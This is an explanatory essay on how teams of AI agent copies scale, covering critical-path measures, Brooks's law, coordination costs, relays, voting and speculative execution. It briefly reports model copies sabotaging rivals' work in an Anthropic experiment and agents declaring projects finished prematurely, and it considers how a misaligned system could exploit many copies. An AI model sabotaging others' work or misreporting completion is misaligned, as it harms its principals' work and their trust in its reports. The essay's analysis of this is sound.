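AI developers have started to use the critical path to train and evaluate teams of agents. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the Kimi Team introduced a measure called critical steps. A step here is one action by an agent, such as a web search. The measure divides a run into stages, in each of which the main agent either acts itself or launches a group of sub-agents that work in parallel:

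critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (the main agent's steps + the steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the main agent uses one step to launch three parallel sub-agents, and they take 5, 7 and 20 steps, the team has taken 33 steps in total but only 21 critical steps. Launching ten more sub-agents that take five steps each leaves the number of critical steps at 21. Splitting the 20-step job into two parallel jobs of ten steps each reduces it to 11.

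Moonshot limited critical steps instead of total steps during training, so that the main agent would learn to divide work evenly. Training could easily end in what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, where the main agent does everything itself. A reward for launching sub-agents discouraged this but created the opposite risk of spurious parallelism, where the main agent launches many sub-agents without usefully dividing the task. The team therefore added a reward for subtasks that sub-agents finished, and gradually reduced both rewards to zero so that only the quality of the result counted.

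On WideSearch, a test in which agents collect many facts from the web, the team was 3 times as fast as a single agent at a target score of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. Over that range, the single agent's time grew about fourfold, while the team's grew much less in absolute terms. It isn't entirely clear what these speedups measure. The report gives them as savings in execution time, while Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website gives them as savings in critical steps, which Moonshot says translate into up to 4.5 times less wall-clock time. WideSearch is also a favourable case, because agents can look up many of the facts independently.

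Other researchers have adopted or adapted the measure. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegating work to sub-agents, uses Moonshot's definition. Counting steps gives a quick file search the same weight as an hour-long test. *SwarmBench* (2026) avoids this by dividing the total duration of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a team's total steps by its critical steps, which gives W/C for the work the team chose to do. On BrowseComp, a test with hard-to-find answers, this ratio was between 1.35 and 1.71 for the models and training methods compared, so about 58% or more of the steps were on the critical path. One likely reason is that an agent often needs one clue before it knows what to search for next.

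A high ratio doesn't prove that the team saved any time, because redundant work raises it too. Before the researchers trained it to delegate, one model in this study, Ling-3-Flash, had a ratio of 1.69 with sub-agents, yet it answered 58% of questions correctly with them and 59% without. A direct comparison with a single agent is more informative. Li and colleagues ran each of the three products on 354 coding tasks, with and without sub-agents. Average running time was higher with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. In the other, sub-agents were faster by 12 seconds in runs that lasted about 40 minutes.

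Kimi Code, running a later Kimi model, was one of the three products, so the savings on WideSearch don't carry over to every kind of task. Sub-agents did speed up some coding tasks, saving at least a fifth of the time in 46 of the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without them. In one successful run, eight sub-agents prepared supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm of a program that extracts text from web pages, and the time fell from 734 seconds to 468.

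A scheduler could try to recognise such cases in advance. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws the dependency graph and sorts the steps into layers, each depending only on earlier ones. It runs a layer in parallel only if the slowest step, plus the time needed to keep the results consistent, is expected to take much less time than running the layer's steps in sequence. On nine writing, planning and programming tasks, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code working without the scheduler. In one task, a mathematics reference book, it was better to write four appendices one after another because they referred to each other so much. The researchers appear to have chosen the system's main setting partly by looking at this task, so the result may make the system look somewhat better than it is.

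A critical path calculation depends on estimates of how long each step will take, and language models are bad at estimating this for their own work. For 59 steps, the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking by time was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.77 for predictions of how much text each step would produce, so SquidAgent uses the amount of text as a stand-in for time. This works when agents spend most of their time writing, but it leaves out time spent waiting for tools, such as a long software test or a training run. In AI research, those waits can make up much of the critical path.

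## Brooks's law: what coordination costs when the workers are copies

A critical-path schedule assumes that workers lose no time explaining the project to each other, agreeing on a design or fixing pieces that don't fit together. Fred Brooks saw this assumption fail while managing the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM mainframes. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book, states Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

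Managers estimated projects in man-months, a unit that treats ten people working for one month as equal to one person working for ten months. That is roughly true of picking cotton, where the pickers need little from each other, but Brooks thought it was badly wrong for programming.

### Why extra programmers can delay a project

New people have to learn the project from the people already doing the work. Suppose each newcomer spends a month learning, produces nothing during it and takes up half of one experienced programmer's time. Five programmers have four months of work left, and their manager adds five more. The team works at half its usual speed for a month and at double speed after that, so it finishes in 2.75 months. If the original five had only one month of work left, the same hiring would make the project take 1.25 months, about a week longer than without it. The law is about late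 projects partly because they have little time left to make up for the time lost to training.

Larger teams also need more communication. A team of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. If every pair needed to talk for 15 minutes a week, each member of a 161-person team would spend the entire 40-hour week talking.

Some tasks can't be divided among workers. Brooks compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. As a rule of thumb, he allotted a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. By that rule, a team that made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else would finish only 1.2 times as fast.

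Brooks also thought that a good program needs one coherent design, as if a single mind had produced it. He wanted one or two people to make the design decisions, and proposed small teams in which specialists support a chief programmer as an operating team supports a surgeon. On a large team, this leaves many members waiting for decisions, but if they make their own, those decisions may conflict.

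### Tests on human projects

Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification. In the 1995 edition of the book, he discussed a simulation by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick in which adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. As in the example above, the effect depends heavily on how early the new people arrive.

The largest tests use records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Some studies of these records found that developers in larger teams each produce less, while others found that a team's output grows in proportion to its size or faster. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote and several co-authors examined why studies with similar data and methods had disagreed. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), they analysed a larger set of more than 200 projects and found that productivity fell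 with team size in all cases. The later paper repeats the central analyses on ten of these projects to check whether the result depends on the software used to extract the data. It also notes that part of the original code for calculating the measures is missing.

A fall in productivity per person is a weaker finding than Brooks's law. If each member of a ten-person team produces 60% as much as someone working alone, the team still produces six times as much as one person. Adding people delays a project only if total output falls, at least for a while. The GitHub studies also compare different projects, and those with many contributors may have more occasional contributors or harder problems left to solve. The studies are good evidence that the need to coordinate reduces each person's output, but they don't show that adding people usually delays a project.

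### The universal scalability law

In Amdahl's formula an extra worker can be useless but never harmful. Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, added a term that allows for harm. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) sets out the result, the universal scalability law, which in the usual notation is:

capacity = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Capacity is the amount of work N workers get done in a given time, relative to one worker. The parameter σ represents contention, the waiting that occurs when workers need something that only one of them can use at a time. The parameter κ represents coherency, the time it takes to keep everyone's copy of shared information consistent. In the formula, κ multiplies N(N − 1), twice the number of pairs of workers, so this term grows in the same way as Brooks's communication channels. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with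 σ as the serial fraction.

Computers that search separate texts in parallel spend almost no time waiting for shared resources or keeping their data consistent. An online reservation system spends time on both, because customers compete for the same seats and every machine needs an up-to-date record of which seats are free.

The team's time per unit of work is the reciprocal of its capacity, or (1 − σ)/N + σ − κ + κN. The first term shrinks as the team grows, while κN increases. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so capacity peaks near N = √((1 − σ)/κ). The table uses σ = 0.05.

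| Workers | κ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | κ = 0.0001 | κ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 0.95 |

With κ at 0.001, the best team has 31 workers and does about nine times as much as one worker. A hundred workers do only 6.3 times as much, and a thousand do less than one. Making κ ten times smaller raises the best team size to about 97, but that team does only 14.4 times as much as one worker, because σ alone would limit the speedup to 20. κ would have to be about one trillionth for the best team to have a million workers.

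These values are only illustrations. An engineer can estimate both for a computer system by running it with different numbers of processors. But a team of people or agents tends to reorganise as it grows, which changes the values, so a curve fitted to five workers is a poor guide to how five thousand would perform.

### Which of these costs copies avoid

Copies have their clearest advantage in training. A new copy only has to learn the project, which it can do by reading code, notes and logs without interrupting anyone. A thousand copies can read at once, so if the notes come to 100,000 tokens, they process 100 million tokens in total, which costs money but adds hardly any time. In the example of the five programmers, this would remove the month at half speed, and adding workers would no longer delay a project with a month to go.

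A developer can even avoid most of the reading by copying an agent that already understands the project, which a human manager can't do with an employee. In SquidAgent, a scheduler designed by Lin and colleagues, each worker starts from a copy of the main agent's session, so it has the plans and decisions that the main agent has already made.

Once the copies start working separately, however, what each one learns reaches the others only through messages, and they may not make good use of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and the facts that should have changed their minds were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos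 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The test is deliberately difficult, and human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Still, it shows that a group of agents with identical weights can lose information that one agent would have used.

Agents can send each other messages faster than people can, but this doesn't reduce the number of pairs that may need to communicate. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents that could exchange messages for up to 100 rounds. The models largely failed to coordinate in teams of 50 or 100. *Silo-Bench* ran each combination only once, so small differences between team sizes mean little.

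Copies also get in each other's way when they change the same material. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared collection of code. As the teams grew, the share of proposed changes that agents merged into the main version fell, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer conflicts, but mainly because their agents rarely touched one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5's agents edited the same files and still merged most of their changes. Newer models seem better at avoiding conflicts, but all the games were bad, so a high merge rate doesn't show that the pieces formed a coherent design.

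Copies with identical weights also tend to make the same choices, a problem Brooks's programmers had to a much smaller degree. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When Anthropic asked another team of agents to make anything impressive, more than half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about. A hundred copies may therefore produce far fewer than a hundred different ideas, and a copy that checks another's work may overlook the same mistake.

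Copies of the same model can also fail to cooperate. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals' work, though 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested agents that served different users but shared a resource, such as a budget. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. These results apply less to copies with a common aim, but they matter for copies of a misaligned system if each treats its own assignment as the goal or if the copies don't recognise each other.

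### The dispute over whether AI repeals the law

Casado and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke* that AI has made Brooks's law more or less irrelevant. Their article, published in Fortune in May, is mostly about companies that build AI models. They write that traditional software needed large teams that had to coordinate, whereas a small team can improve an AI model by training it with more computation and data. A company can therefore spend more money to get better results without hiring many more people. They cite internal data in which the larger AI companies have nearly three times as much annual revenue per employee as other software and technology companies.

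Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the view that such companies can use large sums well. Nagaraj is a professor at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. Their argument about computation could still be right, but revenue per employee is weak evidence for it, because it depends on demand and prices and doesn't show what happens when a late project gets more workers. The companies they describe avoid the problem by keeping their teams small, which is close to what Brooks recommended. Casado and Nagaraj also accept that Brooks's observation applies to building traditional software, and they do not discuss whether a thousand AI agents would coordinate better than a thousand programmers.

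Wes McKinney, the software engineer who created the data-analysis library pandas, makes the contrary case in an essay on the "Mythical Agent-Month", republished by O'Reilly. He argues that fewer people have to coordinate when agents do the work, but that separate sessions can produce contradictory plans that a person must reconcile. He uses Brooks's later distinction between accidental complexity, which comes from tools and programming languages, and essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself. Agents are very good at handling accidental complexity, but McKinney finds that they also create more of it. Two of his projects ran into trouble as they approached 100,000 lines of code, because each agent had to work through the clutter left by earlier ones. His colleagues at the software company Posit saw agents struggle much more in programs of over a million lines.

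McKinney's evidence is personal experience, and he admits he may be trying to justify his own relevance. He also thinks the problems might look quaint in two years, so the 100,000-line figure shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit. His point about design is more likely to last. Cheap computation lets a developer write more code and send more messages, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do, and every extra feature gives later agents more to understand.

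### When a team succeeds less often than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), the most systematic comparison of agent teams, tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and combined the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams had a lead agent, but the workers could also message each other directly.

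The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025. Every team had the same tools and instructions as the single agent and about the same total computation. The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the six task sets, and how much higher or lower the teams' rates were in relative terms.

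| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Centralised teams did best on financial analysis, where they completed 63.1% of the tasks. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which summarises an earlier version with 180 combinations, gives the gain as 80.9%. On the sixth task set, command-line work, independent teams did 1.7% better than one agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Across all task sets and structures, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

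Records of individual runs help explain the difference between finance and Minecraft. To assess a merger, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations, and the lead agent could combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three actions: it looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Two of the three had nothing useful to do, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory.

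These percentages are changes in the agents' success rate, which Amdahl's law does not address. On a project made of one long chain, the law predicts only that extra workers will be idle, which does no harm. The Minecraft teams did worse than one agent because they used part of a limited budget on messages and split among themselves the knowledge that each step needed. A sequential dependency can therefore reduce the chance of success as well as limit the speedup.

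How far this result applies depends heavily on the fixed budget. Kim and colleagues in effect compared giving a certain amount of computation to one agent with dividing it among several. A developer or a misaligned system with many spare computers can give every copy a full budget, and would probably lose less than the Minecraft teams did. But more computation would not have made the two redundant agents useful, and they might still have confused the third.

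Mistakes also spread differently depending on the team's structure. The researchers estimated an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones, where the lead agent can catch errors before it combines the results. The revised paper defines this factor as the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens that the agents used, although Kim and Liu describe it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The order of the four structures is plausible, but the estimates don't show that an unsupervised team makes 17 times as many errors as a single agent. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks on average and single agents on 53%, a failure rate about 1.2 times as high.

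Kim and colleagues also found that teams usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, which makes sense because a capable agent leaves less room for improvement. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the precise figure suggests, because its effect is no longer clearly significant after correcting for the number of effects tested and for having only six sets of tasks. Most experiments used no more than four agents. In one with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The researchers also fitted a curve in which total reasoning turns rise roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, but the fit combines different team structures and can't reliably predict how many turns very large teams would need.

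### How much of the cost better organisation removes

If the same agents do much better under a different arrangement, at least part of the coordination overhead comes from bad management. Lin and colleagues provide some of the best evidence, because they removed parts of SquidAgent one at a time. They distinguish two kinds of extra work that come from working in parallel. Re-exploration is each worker rediscovering what the main agent already knows, and alignment is making separately written pieces consistent. SquidAgent reduces re-exploration by copying the main agent's session to every worker. It reduces alignment work by having the main agent write down shared names, formats and other conventions before the workers begin.

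Without these measures, running agents in parallel often didn't save time. Across nine writing and programming tasks, Claude Code working alone produced 17.2 words of finished output per second. Of six other systems, most of which used several agents, five were slower and the fastest reached 19.2. SquidAgent reached 38.1. It scored 98% for quality against Claude Code's 97%, although the judge was another Claude model.

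| Version, on four of the nine tasks | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 22.4 |
| SquidAgent without its scheduling rule | 29.1 |
| SquidAgent without copied sessions | 30.9 |
| SquidAgent without shared conventions | 32.6 |
| Complete SquidAgent | 42.9 |

Removing any one of the three parts cut SquidAgent's advantage over Claude Code by half to two-thirds. The rule for when not to use parallel workers mattered most. These tasks had clear specifications and produced a lot of text, so the gains may be smaller for research, where a team often can't write down the right conventions until it has tried something.

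*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses research on human organisations to design a system for difficult mathematics. Groups of agents tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early, so the system first has agents explore alternatives separately, then has a team check each promising answer. The researchers tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a benchmark called ArXivMath. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), an ordinary team of four solved 13 (57%), and the phased system solved 18 (78%). With so few problems the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 8 and 18 is large. Separating the agents while they explore should help with the shared blind spots, though it can't make copies of one model as different as people are.

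In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. Which arrangement did better depended on the task, and the gain was as large as 13 percentage points. A developer therefore can't rely on the same arrangement for every project, and may need several attempts to find a good one.

Telling agents how to organise has been less effective. In the fantasy game experiment, Anthropic gave some teams fixed roles and others a chief executive, but neither instruction made much difference. Arrangements that software enforces have done better. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams worked faster when a program assigned the functions in advance. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, many group food orders that had failed succeeded once agents were prevented from ordering until they had read their messages. *When the Mythical Man-Month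 Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that structured communication gives a better balance of quality, cost and delay than existing systems as the number of agents grows. Instructions about roles are still sometimes useful, as when Paliskara's agents shared a budget and an appointed leader helped.

Very large teams can reduce the number of links between workers by using a hierarchy. If a million workers report to managers in groups of ten, and the managers report upwards in the same way, there are about 1.1 million reporting links instead of 500 billion pairs, which would greatly reduce κ in Gunther's formula. But instructions now pass through six levels, and each manager has to summarise them. If every summary kept 95% of what mattered, the workers at the bottom would receive about 74% of it.

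A hierarchy does less to reduce σ, the waiting for things that only one worker can do at a time. A lead agent that reviews each worker's changes for one minute a day has no time left once it has 1,440 workers. It can hand most reviews to other agents, but if two of them approve incompatible changes to the shared design, someone has to choose between the changes, and the work that depends on that choice has to wait.

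## Using many copies on a single chain of dependent steps

A chain of dependent steps takes a minimum amount of time, but the same agent doesn't have to do every step. In the booking-system example, one agent could write the specification, another could build the server and a third could build the app, and the project would still take 15 days. Agents that can't keep working for 15 days might therefore still be able to complete the project, if each can finish its own step and the next can continue from there.

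Copies can help with a chain of dependent steps by taking turns, by making several attempts at each step, or by starting later steps on a guess about earlier results. Taking turns and making repeated attempts mostly raise the chance of finishing the chain. Guessing can also shorten the time it takes, but the number of copies needed grows very fast.

### Taking turns

Ought, a research nonprofit, tried this with people in 2018 to learn whether a group can solve a hard problem when each person works on a small piece of it, an idea it called factored cognition. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers tried puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a short program. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. In the relay, each player had ten minutes and then passed the notes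 and code to someone new to the problem. The players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code. The line stayed in the program to the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the problem and also search the code. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

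The low success rate is weak evidence against relays. Ought (2018) described its experiments as exploratory and not as a serious test of the idea. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles had at most five turns, or 50 minutes of work, and nobody carefully compared the results with those of people working alone. The experiment is more useful for showing how relays lose time. If a player needs eight minutes of each ten-minute turn to catch up, the relay takes five times as long as one person who remembers everything. AI agents read far faster than people and can work for much longer than ten minutes, so catching up should take a much smaller share of each turn.

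Software agents face the same problem whenever a project outgrows one session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* explains that each new session starts with no memory of the previous one. Without help, agents left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too early, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025). Anthropic had one agent begin by creating a list of required features, a progress file and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. In each later session, an agent made some progress, tested the program in a web browser and left the code in working order. A later version used three agents and separated evaluating the work from producing it. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that runs of this version had five to fifteen rounds and sometimes lasted four hours.

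The next instance needs the work, the goal and a way to test whether what it has inherited is sound. It also needs to know which approaches failed and why earlier instances made their choices. An instance can easily leave these out because the finished code doesn't show them. Notes can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans list a related study of how people pass on strategies for using a tool. In that study, trying to explain why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps by discouraging experiments. An instance that inherits a confident but wrong diagnosis of a fault could lose more time than one that inherits nothing.

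Handing work to a fresh instance can be worthwhile even when the old one could continue. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as their context window (the text they can take into account at once) fills. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a similar effect in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read in the longer version. A fresh instance that receives only what it needs for one step avoids some of this loss of accuracy.

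It is hard to predict what information the next copy will need. A common method is to have the model summarise its session and discard the rest, but a detail that seemed unimportant may later explain a fault. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that instead keeps a complete log outside the model. An agent can go back to any part of the log, and if the program running the agent crashes, a replacement can resume from the last recorded event. The best arrangement also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic restarted it with a cleared window. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the restarts no longer helped.

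Teams of agents working in parallel also need a shared record. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic set Claude to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs solved the problem. In a later run without that platform, 1,000 agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

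The longest chain that AI copies have completed so far had more than a million steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model writing out the whole solution usually fails beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead gave each move to fresh instances of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each instance received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system made every move correctly.

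This relay worked because the position of the disks contains all the information about earlier moves that the next move depends on. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so no instance had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Debugging a large program is nearly the opposite, because the right next step may depend on dozens of earlier observations that nobody wrote down. A million-step chain can therefore be easier to hand over than a twenty-step chain in which each step depends on a detailed understanding of all the earlier ones.

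### Trying each step several times

If every instance sometimes fails, a long relay will almost certainly fail at some step unless the team can catch and repeat failed steps. A simple model that Ord (2025) proposed for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* shows how much repetition can help. It assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

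Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and the project is a chain of 160 hours. That is ten horizons, so one run succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If the chain is divided into twenty links of eight hours, each attempt at a link succeeds about 71% of the time, because two links make up one horizon and 0.71 squared is about 0.5. With one attempt per link, the chain still succeeds only 0.1% of the time, so dividing it doesn't help by itself. But if five copies attempt each link and a perfect check picks out a correct result, all five fail only 0.2% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 96% of the time.

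| Twenty links of eight hours | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each link | 0.1% |
| Five attempts, perfect check | 96% |
| Five attempts, check passes 1% of wrong results | 88% |
| Five attempts, check passes 10% of wrong results | 43% |
| Five attempts, perfect check, 10% chance that a link defeats every copy | 12% |

The five attempts at each link use at most 800 agent-hours in total. Without checks between links, about 3,240 copies would have to run the whole chain separately to have the same 96% chance of at least one success, which would take up to 518,000 agent-hours. With either method, the twenty links take at least 160 hours if the agents work at a person's pace, because copies can attempt the same link at the same time but the links must be done in order.

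#### When the check makes mistakes

Some steps can be checked almost perfectly. A program called a proof checker can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, and a developer can compare a new sorting program's output with that of an old one. But for a research plan or the design of a large system, people may not find out whether a step was right until much later.

Suppose the check passes all correct results but also one in ten wrong ones, and the team uses the first result that passes. About 4% of links then end with a wrong result that the team accepts, and the chance of getting through all twenty falls to 43%. Unlimited attempts would raise this only to 44%, because they don't fix errors that the check misses. After the first few attempts, a developer gains more from improving the tests than from adding copies. The model is too pessimistic in treating any error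 as fatal. In practice, a later instance may notice the error and go back, though whatever depended on it must then be redone.

Voting can take the place of a check. In the Hanoi experiment, fresh instances proposed a move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer and the votes are independent, the chance of a perfect run of s steps with a required lead of k votes is:

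chance of no errors = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^s

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a single vote per move gives practically no chance of finishing the million moves correctly. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The votes on one move can run in parallel, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of moves. But voting fails when most copies make the same mistake, and it is hard to apply to steps such as writing a program, where two correct answers may look nothing alike.

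#### When every copy fails at the same step

The 96% figure assumes that a second copy's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the first one failed. If each link instead has an independent 10% chance of being too hard for every copy, the chain succeeds only about 12% of the time, even with a million copies per link. If every failure is due to the link's difficulty rather than luck, five attempts are no better than one, and the chain's chance of success falls back to 0.1%.

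Real tasks seem to be somewhere in between. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Copies therefore fail together more often than the simple model assumes.

The constant failure rate is also doubtful. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's fitted curve, the success rate falls more slowly for long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. With a slope that matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure, the 160-hour run would succeed about 9% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the twenty links with five independent attempts at each would succeed about 92% of the time. Dividing the work would still raise the success rate, but by a factor of about ten instead of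 a thousand.

Ord now thinks an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. If agents fail mostly near the start, for example by misunderstanding the task, then dividing a project into a relay of twenty links creates twenty chances to misunderstand. If instead some tasks are harder than others, dividing a project doesn't add this risk, but copies will tend to fail at the same links.

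Even in the Hanoi puzzle, where the steps are nearly identical, a few were unusually hard. In a trial that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle for no obvious reason. Discarding answers that were very long or wrongly formatted removed some of these shared errors, since both were signs that a copy's reasoning had gone wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest varying the wording of the instructions, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't affect every copy.

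That may be enough when the wording causes the failure. When the model lacks some knowledge or skill, the team needs a different model, a person, or a plan that avoids the step. A project with several possible routes is therefore much less vulnerable to shared failures than one with a single route, and multiplying the success rates of twenty fixed steps will underestimate its chance of success.

### Starting later steps on a guess

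Speculation means starting a step before the step it depends on has finished. Suppose a test will take a day and can only pass or fail. Two agents can begin the next step immediately, one assuming a pass and the other a failure. The team then keeps the work that matches the result. This saves a day and wastes one agent's work.

The waste multiplies when a team skips several waits. If each earlier step has b possible results, starting a step before the previous d results are known can take b^d branches, one for each combination. With two possible results per step and ten waits skipped, that is 2^10, or 1,024 branches, and at most one will match the actual results. With ten possible results per step, it is ten billion branches.

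Other agents have to do the ten earlier steps in the meantime. If they speculate too, doing all ten at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 agents. If each step takes a day, about a thousand agents can therefore do ten days' work in one day. A million agents can do about twenty days' work in a day, because each doubling of the team adds only one step.

Guessing each step's result takes far fewer agents than covering every possibility, if the guesses are usually right. Suppose an agent can predict each result correctly 90% of the time, and ten agents start ten consecutive steps based on those predictions. The work is usable up to the first wrong prediction, which is 6.5 steps on average, so ten agents work 6.5 times as fast as one. Covering every possibility takes 1,023 agents to go ten times as fast. If the predictions are right only half the time, the ten agents complete about two steps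 per round. In the booking system, agreeing on a message format before anyone has built the server is a guess of this kind, and it works because the agents who make the guess can also do a lot to make it come true.

Many results are too detailed to guess. A team can prepare for a test to pass or fail, but it can't list every program another agent might write or everything an experiment might show. Speculative steps also have to be easy to undo. An agent can delete code it wrote for the wrong branch, but it can't unsend an email or count on recovering money it has spent. In AI research, a branch may need its own training run, so a team could run out of computing power long before it ran out of copies.

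Racing several complete plans avoids most of this branching. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, observed that some routes to an answer are often much shorter than others. They started several teams of agents on the same question, each with its own plan, and stopped them all as soon as one gave an answer. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web, reading files and writing small programs, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, one team scrolled through Wikipedia and relied on the model's knowledge of where the cities are. The fastest team found a list on another site and wrote a program to look up the coordinates.

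| Teams | Speed compared with one team | Cost compared with one team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| 5 | 1.8 to 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

The share of questions the system solved stayed about the same. On the easiest questions, the fastest of three teams took 125 seconds and five steps on average, and the slowest took 301 seconds and twelve steps. Each team still did its own steps in order, so the gain came from finding a shorter chain. This also explains why five teams were only a little faster than three. Adding teams makes it more likely that one finds the shortest route, but no team can finish faster than that route allows.

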